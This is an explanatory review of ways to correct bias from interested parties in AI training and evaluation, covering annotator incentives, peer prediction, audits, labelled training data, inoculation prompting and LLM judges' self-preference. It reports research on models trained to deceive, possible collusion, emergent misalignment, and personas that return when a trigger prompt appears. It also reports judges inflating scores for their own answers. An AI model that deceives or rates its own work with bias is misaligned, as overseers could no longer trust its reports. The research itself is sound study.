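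*How Humans Help LLMs* also shows how annotators adapt to a fixed pass mark. Suppose a bonus requires 80% careful work. With few checks, a sensible annotator aims well above 80% to allow for bad luck. With more checks, luck matters less, so the annotator can aim barely above the mark. More checking therefore improves the outcome much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict. According to the paper, pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the company's loss from imperfect monitoring by a factor of about 100 under that scheme, but only about 14 under a pass mark.

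Hidden questions catch careless annotators more reliably than partisan ones. The questions need clear answers to be a fair test, but a partisan can see that cheating on them would be obvious, answer them honestly, and favor their employer in close calls. To detect this, the developer needs hidden pairs on which outsiders are split, and has to look at the pattern of each annotator's votes. If outsiders split evenly on each of 50 such pairs, a neutral annotator will choose the employer's answer about 25 times, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An annotator with an offset of one point will choose it about 37 times.

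### Peer prediction

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can score each report by how well it predicts other people's reports, a method called peer prediction. The simplest version pays people for agreeing, but that encourages them to guess the majority's opinion. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but does better to write "lynx", because others are unlikely to know the species.

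In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for comparisons that avoids this. Suppose Ana compares answers X and Y, Ben compares Z and Y, and Cleo compares Z and X. If X is better than Y, Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. When Ana votes for X, she therefore gains a unit if Ben prefers Z to Y and loses one if he prefers Y. She also loses a unit if Cleo prefers Z to X and gains one if Cleo prefers X. If Ana votes for Y, these gains and losses are reversed.

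For example, if X is one point better than Y on the Bradley-Terry scale and Z is halfway between them, Ben chooses Z 62% of the time and Cleo chooses it 38%. Ana then earns an average of 0.49 units by voting for X and loses an average of 0.49 by voting for Y. Chen and colleagues prove that Ana earns the most by voting honestly if the others do too. When everyone follows the same strategy, no stable strategy earns them more than honesty, though reversing every vote earns the same.

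The proof assumes that Ana cares only about the payment. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this type, notes that they generally assume respondents don't care what happens with their answers. That assumption excludes interested parties by definition. The payment can even reward favoritism. If X comes from Ana's employer and Ana is compared with Cleo, a colleague who always votes for X, Ana earns a unit for choosing X however bad it is. A developer who labels stakes can avoid such matches by comparing Ana only with people who don't share her stake. Even then, the bonus works only if it is worth more to Ana than helping her employer.

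Lehmann also calls the evidence that people respond to these payments as intended "sparse and weak", and blames complexity, since people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which people told the truth more often for a fixed fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, though, and nobody had told participants that honesty could be in their interest. Under most mechanisms, honesty earns the highest average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that this may not be enough if pay doesn't rise in a straight line with the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold.

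A language model can be trained on a score without understanding how the score works. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored one model's answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. If the expert gives the other model's answer a 20% probability before reading the first model's answer and 40% after, the score is log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge.

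Peer prediction also detected deception well when the models being tested were more than 100 times the size of the expert. LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The theory covers a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues largely leave open what happens when models collude. Models from the same developer may also share errors without colluding, which would make their wrong answers good predictors of each other.

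### Why an offset goes stale

A correction for bias can lead annotators to vote with more bias. In the earlier example, staff chose their firm's answers in 70% of comparisons with rivals and outsiders did so in 55%, so the developer subtracted an offset of 0.65, on the log-odds scale, from the firm's lead in the staff votes. If staff learn of this, they can choose the firm's answers in 82% of comparisons. That raises the lead to 1.50, and subtracting 0.65 leaves 0.85, the same inflated lead as before the correction. If they choose the firm's answers every time, no fixed offset is large enough to correct for this.

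Even a fair-minded employee has a reason to exaggerate. If staff voted exactly as outsiders do, the correction would turn the firm's true lead of 0.20 into a deficit of 0.45. An employee who wants only an accurate result would therefore have to add the favoritism the developer expects. Human advisers may react similarly when their interests are disclosed.

The developer can instead measure the offset again on the votes it is about to correct. In a random audit, the developer waits until staff have voted, then sends a random sample of the pairs to outsiders. If staff have moved to 82%, the developer measures an offset of 1.50 − 0.20 = 1.30, and subtracting it restores the lead of 0.20. Staff can't behave well only on the audited pairs, because those pairs are chosen after they vote. With 100 outside votes the standard error is again about 0.2, so the audit will still miss small changes in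 behavior.

Secret reference items, which outsiders have judged in advance, measure the offset more quickly but are easier to game. Staff who recognize them can vote like outsiders on those items and choose the firm in 82% of the rest. The measured offset is then zero and the false lead is 1.50, larger than under the old fixed correction. The developer therefore needs to replace the items regularly and draw them from the same sources as ordinary work.

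If the developer applies last quarter's offset to this quarter's votes, staff can gain for three months each time they exaggerate more. Computing the offset from the current quarter's audit removes that gain.

Audits can also help payments encourage honesty. Lehmann notes that a good scoring rule still rewards honesty if the developer checks only some reports, as long as each has a chance of being checked. For an interested party, the expected penalty for dishonesty must also exceed the gain from it. If a dishonest vote is worth $2 to an annotator and the developer audits one vote in 20, the penalty must exceed $40. It must be even higher if audits sometimes miss dishonest votes.

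If staff vote for their firm in every comparison with a rival, no audit can recover their real judgments, and the developer has only the outsiders' judgments of those pairs.

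## Does training on labeled data work better than removing the suspect part?

Offsets and audits correct votes, but interested parties also write text that models learn from. A company's staff may write example answers for a chatbot, and its advertising is among the web pages used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer can't correct text with an offset, but can delete it, or keep it with a label and train the model to treat labeled text differently.

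Researchers have compared training on labeled data with removing the suspect part, but their labels recorded a text's quality, its origin or an unwanted trait, never the author's stake in the subject. The results therefore apply to interested parties only by analogy.

### Marking text instead of deleting it

In conditional training, the developer puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each piece of text and trains the model on all of it. When people use the model, the developer puts the good marker first. Without markers, a model learns to imitate the whole mixture:

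$$p(\text{text}) = p(\text{good})\,p(\text{text} \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(\text{text} \mid \text{bad})$$

If a tenth of the training sentences are abusive, about a tenth of what the model writes will be abusive too. If the sentences are marked as good or bad, the model learns the two kinds separately, and the good marker prompts it to write the non-abusive kind. Filtering also aims to prevent abusive output, but it deletes the bad text, so the model learns no grammar or facts from it.

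*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct comparison. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) to avoid offensive language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, or write Python code that follows a standard style guide. Automatic checkers scored every sentence or line of code in the training data. To test filtering, the researchers dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the rest until the model had processed the same amount of text.

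Markers cut the average toxicity score of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They also reduced personal information more than filtering did, but filtering produced better Python style. The evidence on ability was mixed. In the personal information and Python tasks, filtering moved the model's writing furthest from that of a much larger model, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a sign of lost ability. Yet the filtered model did better than the one trained with markers on HumanEval, which tests whether code works and so measures more directly what a programmer wants.

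The comparison was also uneven because the markers applied to single sentences or lines, while filtering removed whole documents, including their good sentences. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked much better at this finer level. An author's stake usually applies to the whole document, so stake labels might not have this advantage.

### When the good data run out

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on a model with 7.5 billion parameters. An LLM judge graded mathematical texts on a five-step scale from "low" to "high", and the researchers put each grade in front of its text. They then trained on the top grade alone, the top two grades or the top three. The texts kept their grades in every run, so the runs differed only in how much text the researchers removed.

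Keeping some lower-graded text helped at every amount of computation, and the advantage grew as training went on. The model trained only on the top grade eventually got worse, probably because it had repeated a small collection too many times. Deleting text therefore does more harm when little good text remains, just as excluding votes does more harm when few are left. None of the runs included the two lowest grades, so the experiment doesn't show that the worst text was worth keeping.

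Asking for the best label did not always give the best results. After training on computer code, the model solved 36.0% of HumanEval problems when asked for the "high" label and 44.8% when asked for "medium-low". With ordinary training, it solved 35.6%. Only about 3.5% of the code had the top grade, and Cui and colleagues describe that code as stylistically narrow.

In another coding test, a model trained on a broader mix scored 21.8% with the "high" label and 49.6% with no label. The label led it to use longer, more descriptive function names, like those in the highly graded texts, and 58.3% of its "high" answers didn't use the name the test expected. This naming habit had nothing to do with whether the code worked. When the researchers supplied the function name, the model scored 59.4% with the label and 52.1% without it.

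### Labels that give the origin

A label can also identify a text's source and let the model learn what that source implies. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on labeled text, averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7. Selecting the best 70% of a larger collection gave 56.0, but that collection had already been through the same quality filter, so a second pass had less to remove. Gao and colleagues do not claim that labeling generally works better than selection, and they ran each experiment only once.

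The addresses also gave users some control over the model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses also worked as labels, and the researchers conclude that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. This suggests that labeling an interested party with a consistent anonymous ID might provide much of the benefit of using a name, as annotator IDs did in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues.

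The last 10% of training, which left out the addresses, was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout scored 28.8 on a hard science test when given no address, compared with 42.7 for an ordinary model.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used an artificial language to look for the cause of such failures. Five two-way choices determined the grammar of each text, giving 32 possible grammars. During training, half of the texts came with labels that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the model the start of an unlabeled text and checked whether it could finish the text grammatically.

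| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-symbol start | 10-symbol start | 50-symbol start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels could not recognize the grammar from a short sample. With a longer sample, they matched the model trained without labels and sometimes did slightly better. Training with labels reduced the average prediction error only if the labels were also present when the model was used.

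A model trained on labeled advertising might likewise be worse at recognizing a short unlabeled advertisement. That matters more if the model later has to read such material than if the developer only wants to stop it from writing like an advertiser.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The methods so far change what a model writes after a given label. A label might also affect how much the model learns from the labeled text, which is closer to how a reader discounts a biased source.

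Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in two stages. They replaced famous people's names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. In the first stage, they trained the model on statements of who each string stood for, along with questions and answers about the same strings. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.

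In the second stage, the model read statements about new strings, each with one of the two tags, but no questions or answers. It later answered questions about a string better if the statement about it had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it grew with model size and tag reliability.

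The tags could also mislead the model. When the researchers made them highly but not perfectly reliable, the model absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one. An interested party with a good record could exploit this, just as it could exploit Hao and Duan's accuracy weights.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain one of their results. When they asked the model directly who a string stood for, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. On that question, at least, the model had not simply learned to rely more on the reliable source than on an unknown one.

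Later work with more natural text found less sensitivity to sources. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. How credible the documents looked had no strong effect on how firmly the model believed the claim. Clear signs that the documents were false weakened belief only in absurd claims, such as a changed law of gravity, though an explicit instruction to pretend did prevent the model from believing the claim. Models are also poor at discounting doubtful sources in a prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), they moved toward a predictor's answer even when the predictor was described as always wrong.

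Krasheninnikov's model could learn how reliable each tag was by comparing the tagged statements with the answers, whereas Slocum's had only the appearance of credibility. A stake label without a reference set resembles Slocum's case, because nothing in the training data shows the model how much to discount the labeled material.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, and removes the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in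 French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

The method probably works because training changes a model most when the model gives the training text a low probability. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the loss is −log(0.01) = 4.6. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 95%, the loss is only 0.05, so the model learns little about speaking Spanish. It still learns to write in capital letters, because those are still unlikely. Similarly, an offset that accounts for favoritism leaves a reward model with little favoritism to learn.

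In practice, training on labeled data is mainly used to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this in three datasets, but a similar instruction that did not mention the problem had no such effect. Anthropic's researchers also used the method in reinforcement learning for production models, where *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the reported reduction in misalignment at 75–90%.

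#### The trait can come back

Training on labeled data often leaves the trait in the model, and whether it appears depends on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and were written in a distinctive format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%, compared with 31% after ordinary training.

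Instructions other than the original could also trigger the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it at rates from zero to 90%, depending on the training run, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona returned only under very similar wording, so the size of the problem is hard to predict. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts are stronger triggers when the model represents them internally much like the training instruction. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does.

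Training a model on its own outputs helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions and then restored the instruction. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them. Using self-written answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

Inoculating a model against an unwanted trait can also interfere with learning wanted ones. In Tan's first experiment, the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that inoculating a model against playfulness kept it from learning empathy, and that a fixed instruction can make both good and bad traits depend on the prompt.

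#### Proposed repairs

Dymkiewicz and colleagues add the instruction only to suspect examples. They give a small clean set a variety of ordinary prompts and show it to the model more often. In their tests, clean examples were 5% of the data and 25% of training. Across six pairs of traits, such as speaking French and writing in capitals, models trained this way showed more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one than models trained with ordinary inoculation.

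The researchers also tested exclusion by training on the clean 5% alone. This taught much less of the wanted trait than the labeled mixture did, and repeating the clean examples for longer led to many unusable answers in some tests. But training on 20 times as many clean examples, with no suspect data, taught less of the unwanted trait than the labeled mixture did. In these tests, labeling was the better choice when clean data were scarce, but exclusion was safer when they were plentiful.

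Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while training the model and remove it afterwards. In three tests for accidental triggers, the simplest version created fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for traits that no instruction could bring out, such as a cipher the model did not yet know. However, averaged over all nine tests in the study, it lost more of the wanted trait, and the results varied too much to show how large the improvement is.

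*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the instruction with a newly learned word, but every tested prompt that resembled the training context still increased misalignment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further stage of training that teaches the model to answer the same way whether or not the old instruction is present.

### Removal can fail too

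Filters miss some bad examples, and even a small remainder can have hidden effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string, which resembles code, 22.3% of them were misaligned. A developer who deleted most of the bad examples and then ran only standard tests could miss this problem.

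*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering out unsafe pictures barely reduced quality. But models produced unsafe images even when the filter detected none in their training data. Further training on only safe pictures made the problem worse in every case.

Removing bad text can also leave a model less able to recognize it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding 4chan text to the training data made a model more toxic by default, but less toxic after researchers steered it away from such language. The benefit held only up to a certain share of toxic text.

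Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found a similar benefit with dangerous biology. They put a marker before hazardous sentences, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them otherwise. Users do not get the marker. The table compares this method with refusal training alone and with RMU, which makes a trained model forget a subject.

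| Treatment of Qwen2.5-14B | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marker and refusal training | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusal training alone blocked the most hazardous answers but also many harmless ones. Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The main comparison includes no model trained from the start without the hazardous text, so it shows that marking works better than these later treatments, but not that it works better than filtering.

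Developers can also combine the two approaches. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered web text, rewrote some harmful passages with explanations, added examples of refusals and tagged the harmful text that remained. Together, these steps cut the success rate of attacks on a small model from 38.8% to 8.4%.

### From quality labels to stakes

Unlike a quality label, a stake label describes a text's author rather than the text itself. Much of what a company's staff write about its products is accurate, so the texts labeled "interested" would be a mixture of good and bad. The model might then learn whatever else sets the two groups apart, as it did with the function names. If most disinterested texts about a medicine are journal articles and most interested ones are advertisements, asking for the disinterested label might produce the style of a journal article without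 making the claims more accurate. A developer could reduce this risk by collecting the same types of text from both groups.

Suppose a developer uses inoculation, training a chatbot on answers by company A's staff with the instruction "You favor company A's products". Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the favoritism could return when a prompt resembles that instruction. A customer's request for an impartial comparison of A's products with a rival's might be such a prompt. General tests would not reveal this, so the developer would need to test the chatbot on questions that name the company, including ones that ask for neutrality.

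Some people won't declare their stakes, so some of their text will end up in the clean set. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that unwanted behavior rose substantially when they put suspect examples among the clean ones, but changed little when they put clean examples among the suspect ones. If that holds for stakes, a developer should treat authors with unknown interests as interested. However, the errors in that study were random, whereas people who hide a stake may be more biased than those who declare one.

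*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that training on labeled data may work even when some suspect text is unlabeled. Its method directs what the model learns from labeled suspect text into a separate group of parameters, which the developer can later delete. In a test on children's stories in two languages, unlabeled text of the suspect kind changed mostly the same parameters. It is unclear whether this would work for favoritism, which is much harder to recognize in a text than a foreign language.

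The texts in these experiments also stayed the same regardless of the label's effect. A company that learned its label reduced its influence could pay outsiders to publish the same claims, much as Huddart's insiders disguised their trades.

None of the studies discussed here ran a direct test, which would use reviews of the same products by staff and by outsiders, along with independent measurements of product quality. Researchers could train one model on all the reviews without labels, one on only the outsiders' reviews, and one on all the reviews labeled with each reviewer's employer. They could then ask each model to compare the products and check its answers against the measurements.

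## Can a model's judgment of its own work be corrected?

An LLM judge that grades its own answers is an interested party, but it is unusually easy to study. It can grade thousands of answers in a day, both its own and other models', and researchers can repeat a question with the names removed or the order of the answers reversed.

### Are the answers simply better?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three models from other developers preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen had therefore, if anything, underrated its answers. Using Llama as the only other judge would have suggested a slight bias in Qwen's favor, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers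 in 50.0% of the same pairs.

Chen and colleagues therefore measure self-preference as the gap between a judge's verdicts and those of the panel, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. By this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

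Small models are also bad judges, though. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reanalyzed these data using its baseline, which is the judge's votes for other models' bad answers to the same questions.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct judge | Votes for its own answer when that answer was worse | Excess over votes for other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
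| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

With the baseline, the order reverses. The smallest judges were close to guessing and would vote for bad answers regardless of who wrote them. The largest judge made far fewer mistakes, but its general error rate explained only about half of its votes for its own worse answers. In the paper's replications of four earlier studies, poor judgment on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A developer should correct for bias only if the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and should otherwise replace it.

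### A regression that separates bias from quality

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimates the bias with a regression. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each responded to 596 prompts that asked for summaries or answers to questions, producing 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators scored every response on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The nine models also scored every response, including their own.

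The regression predicts the rating that judge *j* gives an answer from the average human score *S*:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j[\text{own}] + \lambda_F[\text{relative}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it does not.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| α | The starting level common to all ratings |
| δ<sub>j</sub> | The judge's leniency toward every answer, whoever wrote it |
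| β<sub>j</sub> | How closely the judge's ratings follow the human scores |
| γ<sub>j</sub> | Self-bias: the extra points the judge gives its own answers |
| λ<sub>F</sub> | Family bias: the extra points for answers by other models in the judge's family |
| η<sub>d</sub> | A shift for each of the six dimensions, such as helpfulness |

The self-bias term is an offset, like the one for a firm's staff in a reward model. The human scores serve as the reference set.

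Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate the method with a judge that has a β of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25, leaving out the other terms. If humans score the judge's answer and a rival's at 0.5 each, the judge rates its own answer 0.65 and the rival's 0.40. The bias is harder to see when the answers differ in quality. If humans give the judge's answer 0.3 and the rival's 0.6, the judge's ratings are 0.49 and 0.48, which look fair. If the human scores are swapped, the ratings are 0.73 and 0.24, and only about half of that gap is bias.

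In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mostly on faithfulness, where the annotators saw little difference between models. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

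These biases were small in absolute terms, but nearly all average ratings fell between 0.90 and 1.00. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only 0.02, about the size of the self-bias, so which of them scored higher could depend on which one did the judging.

### Subtracting the bias

Once the regression has estimated γ and λ, the analyst can correct the judge's ratings. In the illustration, subtracting 0.25 from the judge's rating of its own answer lowers it from 0.65 to 0.40, the same as the rival's. Dividing by the β of 0.8 then recovers the human score of 0.5. The analyst can correct ratings of new answers without human scores, as long as those answers resemble the ones used to estimate the bias.

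The estimate of self-bias has to be precise enough for the comparison being made. If a judge's ratings typically fall 0.15 from the regression line, 100 answers written by the judge and scored by humans give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.015. That is too imprecise to decide which of two models is better when their scores differ by 0.02. With 900 answers, the standard error falls to 0.005.

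The bias also varied by task and dimension. Most models favored themselves more on open-ended questions than on summarization, and the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves most on logical correctness. A single offset for all tasks would correct some ratings too much and others too little. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend estimating the bias separately for each dimension, and separately for answers from the judge's own model family and from others.

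#### Unreliable human scores

Random errors in human scores can make a good model look biased. In *Play Favorites*, agreement among the annotators averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure is treated as a measure of reliability, about 54% of the variation in the three-person averages would reflect real differences in quality.

This kind of noise flattens the regression's slope, from 0.8 to about 0.43 in the illustration. Suppose an unbiased judge writes answers that are 0.05 better than its rivals'. It will correctly rate them 0.04 higher, but the regression predicts an advantage of only 0.022, so the other 0.018 looks like self-bias. By the same arithmetic, an unbiased judge whose answers are 0.05 worse appears to be biased against itself. This false bias is nearly as large as the 0.02 gap between the leading models.

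The human scores may be fairly reliable despite the low alpha. Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost every answer gets a high score, and all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human scores with ratings from judges in one model family at a time, after removing that family's answers and judgments from the rest of the analysis. The results were similar, so the direction of the biases is more certain than their size. Noise in the human scores does not easily explain why Llama 3 8B marked itself down on faithfulness, because annotators gave the models similar average scores on that measure.

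#### Differences in taste

The regression assumes that the judge and the annotators score style the same way. If a judge gives long answers higher scores than people do and also writes long answers, its preference for length will look like self-bias. If its own answers are unusually short, the same preference can hide self-bias. Controlling for length barely changed Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimates, but they did not test every other feature of style.

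Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers the same way. Rewriting them in an "attractive" style cut self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer can therefore remove some of the bias before judging starts, without estimating it. But the judge then no longer grades the text users would read.

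### Corrections go out of date

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected their ratings in November 2024, and their offsets apply to models that developers have since replaced. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored the answers, and each judge then compared its own answers with others that had nearly the same score. The researchers counted how often the judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

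Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, choosing its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, at 19.3% against 42.2%. The bias was 2.4 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 22.6 in DeepSeek-V3.2, so correcting the later version with an offset measured on the earlier one would have left most of its bias in place.

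Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could pick the better answer when the difference was large. Only 13 of the 20 did so at least 80% of the time, and only three of those had a bias within 8 points of zero. But their baseline measures how often a judge picks an arbitrary rival's answer, so a judge that generally favors detailed answers will still seem biased if its own answers are unusually detailed.

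*The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids this problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank seven other judges give the same answer. Across 620 questions from doctors, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, in a list of eight. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, but its bias averaged 0.89 places in simulated conversations with patients. Using the first figure to correct its rankings in those conversations would overcorrect them by about two places.

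A judge's apparent bias can also depend on whether it scores or ranks answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra may be a strict grader, which the leniency term in *Play Favorites* would account for. An analyst who ignored leniency would adjust Terra's scores for itself upward and make its favoritism worse. This study also uses only other models' judgments as its standard for accurate grading, because the physicians' review is incomplete.

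#### Does self-preference survive without style?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's choices highly.

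After controls for quality and leniency, the average self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges. It fell to almost exactly zero when two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores were excluded. In a further analysis that kept all ten and let the effect differ by judge, the average was not significant, but the differences between judges were large. This fits the mix of positive and negative biases that Yang and colleagues found. A particular judge may therefore still need the correction even when the average is near zero.

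Chae and colleagues then told judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was called "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model", regardless of who had made it. In a second test, on research proposals, the same kind of label raised overall scores but lowered scores for feasibility. A developer who labels sources should therefore keep the labels in the analyst's records and out of the judge's instructions.

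Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias, though. In the medical study, self-preference was present without the names, and showing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. The names may have had a different effect from the phrase "your own" because a model does not necessarily connect a product name with itself.

Yang and colleagues instructed judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of those choices. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

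### Barring models from judging themselves

Exclusion looks attractive here because other judges are easy to get. A developer can use a panel of models and drop each model's verdicts on its own answers, without fitting a regression or collecting human scores.

The remaining judges may still come from the same family as the model they grade. *Who Judges Matters* used panels of judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and all four families gained from having a related model on the panel, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing different judges of the same answers showed a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other models misleadingly made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better.

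Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. They gave each word or word fragment in a relative's answer a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though familiar wording could also accompany qualities that deserve a higher score.

If one of the four judges on a panel is related to the model being scored and has a bias of 6.7 points, it moves the panel's average by about 1.7 points. The median gap between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2 was 1.09 points when the researchers checked it. Including one judge from every model family cancels the biases only partly, because they are unequal. In a comparison between Gemma and Llama, whose biases are 8.4 and 3.4 points, Gemma would still gain about 1.3 points.

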